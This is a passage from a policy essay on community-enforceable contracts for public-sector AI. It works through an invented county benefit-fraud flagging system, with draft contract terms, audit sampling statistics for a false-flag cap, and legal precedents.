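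These duties have not yet taken effect for systems that assess benefit claims. They start on December 2, 2027 for this group of high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). EU lawmakers postponed the start date partly because the technical standards were late.

The main federal rules on AI in the United States are memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Both versions set minimum practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI. The current memo applies these practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public.

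A companion memo on purchasing requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor an AI system's performance and risks, according to Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*. The memo only encourages agencies to make suppliers correct problems that arise when a model changes. Neither memo binds a county that buys its own system.

The Constitution does bind counties. In 1970 the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud without that kind of protection. A review of about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement found that 93% were wrong. Claimants sued and eventually won a $20 million settlement. The threat of a similar lawsuit gives claimants elsewhere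 some leverage, but a right to a hearing doesn't let them set the terms on which an agency uses AI.

### Proposals and partial trials

In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "Right to AI", under which people could help govern the AI systems that shape their lives. They describe four levels of control. At the lowest, people are consumers who can do little more than fill in a survey. Companies lead at the second level and governments at the third. At the highest, citizens hold real authority through bodies such as assemblies and data trusts (which manage data on a community's behalf).

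For now, they recommend local AI councils that begin as advisory bodies and might gain decision-making power over time. The advisory bodies in San Diego and Oakland and at Axon never gained that power, so a council's founding rules would probably need to set a date when its advice becomes binding.

Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, offers model clauses for cities that buy AI. The supplier would have to state which uses the city allows and forbids, keep logs, open the system to independent auditors, and accept conditions for pausing it or restoring an earlier version. Panels of residents could recommend a pause, but only council committees could approve using the system for a new purpose. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that cities should never buy a system they can't inspect, and should not use a system's results to punish people without separate authorization.

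One of Mushkani's experiments in Montréal helps show which promises belong in a contract. Residents compared pairs of AI-generated images of public spaces on qualities such as safety and inclusivity, and gave no preference in 52% of 2,100 comparisons. Mushkani therefore wants cities to record which qualities they can measure and which remain in dispute. A judge can enforce a limit on false accusations, but a clause saying "the system must be fair" would leave the judge to decide what "fair" means because the parties could not agree.

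Other proposals give affected people more direct power:

- Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, describes a public record that links people's complaints to changes in an AI system. Community stewards could pause particular functions, and people could earn continuing payments if the tests they contributed kept finding problems.
- Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want communities to share a veto over military and surveillance uses of AI research, with as much voting power as the technical experts.

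Nobody appears to have tried either the public record or the veto in full. Mushkani based the public record on documents from four urban projects and checked only that its data format worked. Sahoo and colleagues support their veto with a mathematical model of a chain of six organizations. In the model, enforceable responsibility is about 13% without a veto and 100% with one, but the 100% is an assumption, so the model can't show that a veto would work.

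Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and an advisory council that included benefit recipients opposed it. The city tried the model on real applications in 2023 despite the council's objection, and dropped it only after the trial revealed new biases. An agreement could use this kind of trial evidence and give claimants the right to act on it.

### An invented example: Alder County

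Alder County and its figures are invented. The county buys a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. A caseworker investigates each flagged claim, which delays payment by six weeks. The county receives 50,000 legitimate claims a year, each from a different person, and the system wrongly flags 2% of them. That harms 1,000 people a year, even if the caseworkers clear them all. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for the AI Act, classes this kind of system as high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend a payment even when a human makes the final decision.

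The supplier could make the system sound better than that. Suppose the county also receives 1,000 fraudulent claims and the system catches 700. It has classified 49,700 of 51,000 claims correctly, so the supplier can advertise 97% accuracy, even though 1,000 of its 1,700 flags are on legitimate claims. The contract therefore has to specify which rate it limits, which in this example is the share of legitimate claims that the system flags.

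The draft terms below respond to problems in earlier agreements and disputes.

| Draft term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The county, the supplier and the Alder Claimants' Association all sign. Any claimant may enforce the promises. | Only the city can enforce Lancaster's data center agreement against the companies. |
| The system may flag no more than 1% of legitimate claims. | The housing duty in Los Angeles was too vague to enforce. |
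| For three months, nobody acts on the system's flags. It then handles a tenth of claims, then half, then all, and must pass an audit before each step. | Communities usually lose their leverage once a project wins approval. |
| The county tests each model update before the update affects any claim. | A promise about one model may mean little after the supplier replaces it. |
| The county pays auditors whom it and the association choose together. It can't cut their pay because of what they find. | In Los Angeles, wage reports arrived years late and hiring reports never appeared. |
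| If the system fails an audit, or an audit is 30 days late, the association may pause the system. Caseworkers then handle claims without it. | Neighbors of xAI's turbines waited months for a court to decide whether to halt them. |
| A court may order the county to keep its promises, recheck delayed claims and pay what it owes with interest. | New York State did not collect the damages due at Atlantic Yards. |
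| The county may not use the flags for another purpose unless every party agrees. | San Diego police used plate readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. |

Without the rule on late audits, the county could avoid a bad result by never holding an audit. Regular audits also make a breach more likely to be found, so the contract can deter one with a smaller penalty. But even a system that met the 1% cap could wrongly flag 500 people a year, so the contract should also require the county to pay a flagged claim within ten days unless a caseworker gives a specific reason for doubting it.

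However well the agreement is drafted, Alder County needs a reason to sign it. The association might persuade the county board to withhold approval of the purchase, or threaten a lawsuit like the one in Michigan. If neither worked, it would need help from the state, which could require an agreement as a condition of funding and appoint an arbitrator to settle the terms if talks failed. Inuit organizations in Nunavut already have a similar right when they negotiate with mining companies.

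### Checking the 1% cap

To measure the false-flag rate, auditors need to know which claims were legitimate, so counting flags isn't enough. They would have to draw claims at random, whether or not the system had flagged them, and have caseworkers investigate each one without seeing the system's result. Among 2,000 claims found to be legitimate this way, they should expect the system to have flagged about 40 if its true rate is 2%, and about 20 if it is 1%.

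The actual number will vary because of sampling error, the luck of which claims end up in the sample. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of legitimate claims in the sample and p is the true false-flag rate. The standard deviation is about 4.4 flags at a 1% rate and 6.3 at 2%. About 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations of the expected number, so a system exactly at the cap would usually produce between 11 and 29 false flags, and one at twice the cap between 28 and 52.

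A result of 22 false flags would not prove that the county had broken its promise, so the contract needs a rule for unclear results. The county might want a system to fail only if it produces 30 or more false flags. Under that rule, a system exactly at the cap would fail by chance about 2% of the time, and a system with a 2% false-flag rate would pass about 4% of the time. But a system with a 1.5% rate, which would wrongly flag 750 people a year, would pass about half the time.

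The claimants would prefer to make the county prove it had complied. A system at the cap would produce 12 or fewer false flags only about 4% of the time, so a result that low is good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. The two sides could agree that the system passes with 12 or fewer, fails with 30 or more, and needs a larger sample for any result in between.

A sample of 8,000 legitimate claims would halve the uncertainty in the estimated rate. Auditors would then expect 80 false flags at the cap and 120 at a rate of 1.5%, a gap of more than four standard deviations. If each investigation cost $50, though, checking 8,000 claims would cost $400,000, compared with $100,000 for 2,000.

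Even a large sample can miss harm to a small group. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that average scores can hide harm to minorities. If 5% of Alder's claimants spoke Vietnamese, a sample of 2,000 would include about 100 of them. If the system wrongly flagged 6% of those 100, it would add only about six flags to the total. The auditors should draw extra claims from groups like this and report each group's results separately.

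### Scattered people and changing models

Scattered benefit claimants are easier to organize than rejected tenants because the county has the claimants' addresses. The county could include the association's details in every decision letter and pay an independent body to run elections for the association's board. If the county chose a friendly charity to sign instead, the agreement would be captured from the start. Mushkani proposes that the public record show when an intermediary speaks for affected people, which would make such capture easier to spot.

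An enforceable agreement won't work for every AI system. Nobody has a list of everyone a general-purpose chatbot affects, and no association could plausibly sign on their behalf. Laws that let any injured person sue would probably protect more of those people than a contract could.

A supplier may also change its model many times a year, and investigating 2,000 claims after each update would be slow and expensive. But once auditors know which claims in a sample are legitimate, they can run each new version on the same claims and compare the flags. Programmers call this a regression test, and Mushkani proposes something similar for problems that communities report.

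The supplier must never see the sample, or it could adjust the model to pass. The auditors would also need a new sample once or twice a year, because both claims and fraud methods change. A supplier that changed its model every day without notice could not meet these terms, so the county would have to choose one that could keep a version of its model fixed.

### The supplier's model and its secrets

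Alder's supplier might build its product on a model from a large AI developer that has no contract with the county. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that communities can't realistically take part in training such models, which can cost more than a billion dollars. Their paper focuses on the systems that other organizations build on top of these models.

Claimants can protect themselves without controlling the original model. The harm occurs when the county acts on a flag, which it can always stop doing. The county can also require its supplier to give notice of updates and access for tests. If the AI developer retires the version that passed, caseworkers would have to take over until a replacement passes, so the county must keep enough of them. The agreement would not fix the model for anyone else, and another county could go on using the version that Alder had paused.

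The auditors can count mistakes without seeing the supplier's trade secrets, such as its code, because they need only the claims and the flags, which the county already has. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when someone wants to know why the system flagged them. In Houston, a teachers' union sued over software that rated teachers by their students' test scores, because the company behind it kept the formula secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The school district then agreed not to fire teachers over such scores as long as nobody could verify them.

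Alder's contract could let auditors examine the model under a confidentiality agreement and have a court settle disputes about what is secret, as at the Stillwater mines. Some secrecy is reasonable because people planning fraud could learn from a published list of warning signs.

### Local vetoes and elected government

Critics cited by Mushkani and colleagues argue that citizen bodies may lack expertise, put local prejudices first, or leave every town with different rules. The association's pause could also impose costs on people it doesn't represent. Suppose making Alder's system cautious enough to meet the 1% cap cut the fraudulent claims it caught from 700 to 550. At $2,000 a claim, the county would lose $300,000 a year to spare 500 people a delay, or $600 per person.

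People could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth accepting, and an elected county board has more right to decide than an association of claimants. Under the draft terms, the board decides, because the cap takes effect only if the board agrees to it. The association can pause the system only after a failed or late audit. Sahoo and colleagues would similarly limit the veto they propose, with thresholds set in advance and a right of appeal.

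An American court might still object to a private group holding power over a public program, as courts have objected to zoning rules that let neighbors block a building at will. A fixed trigger and a quick appeal to an arbitrator would make the pause look more like ordinary contract enforcement. The agreement should also have a short term, perhaps two years, so that a newly elected board could soon renegotiate the cap. The outright refusal that Mei and Broyde support is easier to defend for a tribal government, which has its own legal authority and usually its own elections, than for a tenant council that few tenants may have chosen.

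The right remedy also depends on what happens when the system stops. Alder's caseworkers can process claims without it, so the county mainly loses money and time during a pause. If a system ranks emergency calls, suddenly pausing it could delay ambulances for people who had no part in the dispute. An agreement on that kind of system should instead require a return to the last version that passed its tests, with human dispatchers checking its rankings until an arbitrator rules.
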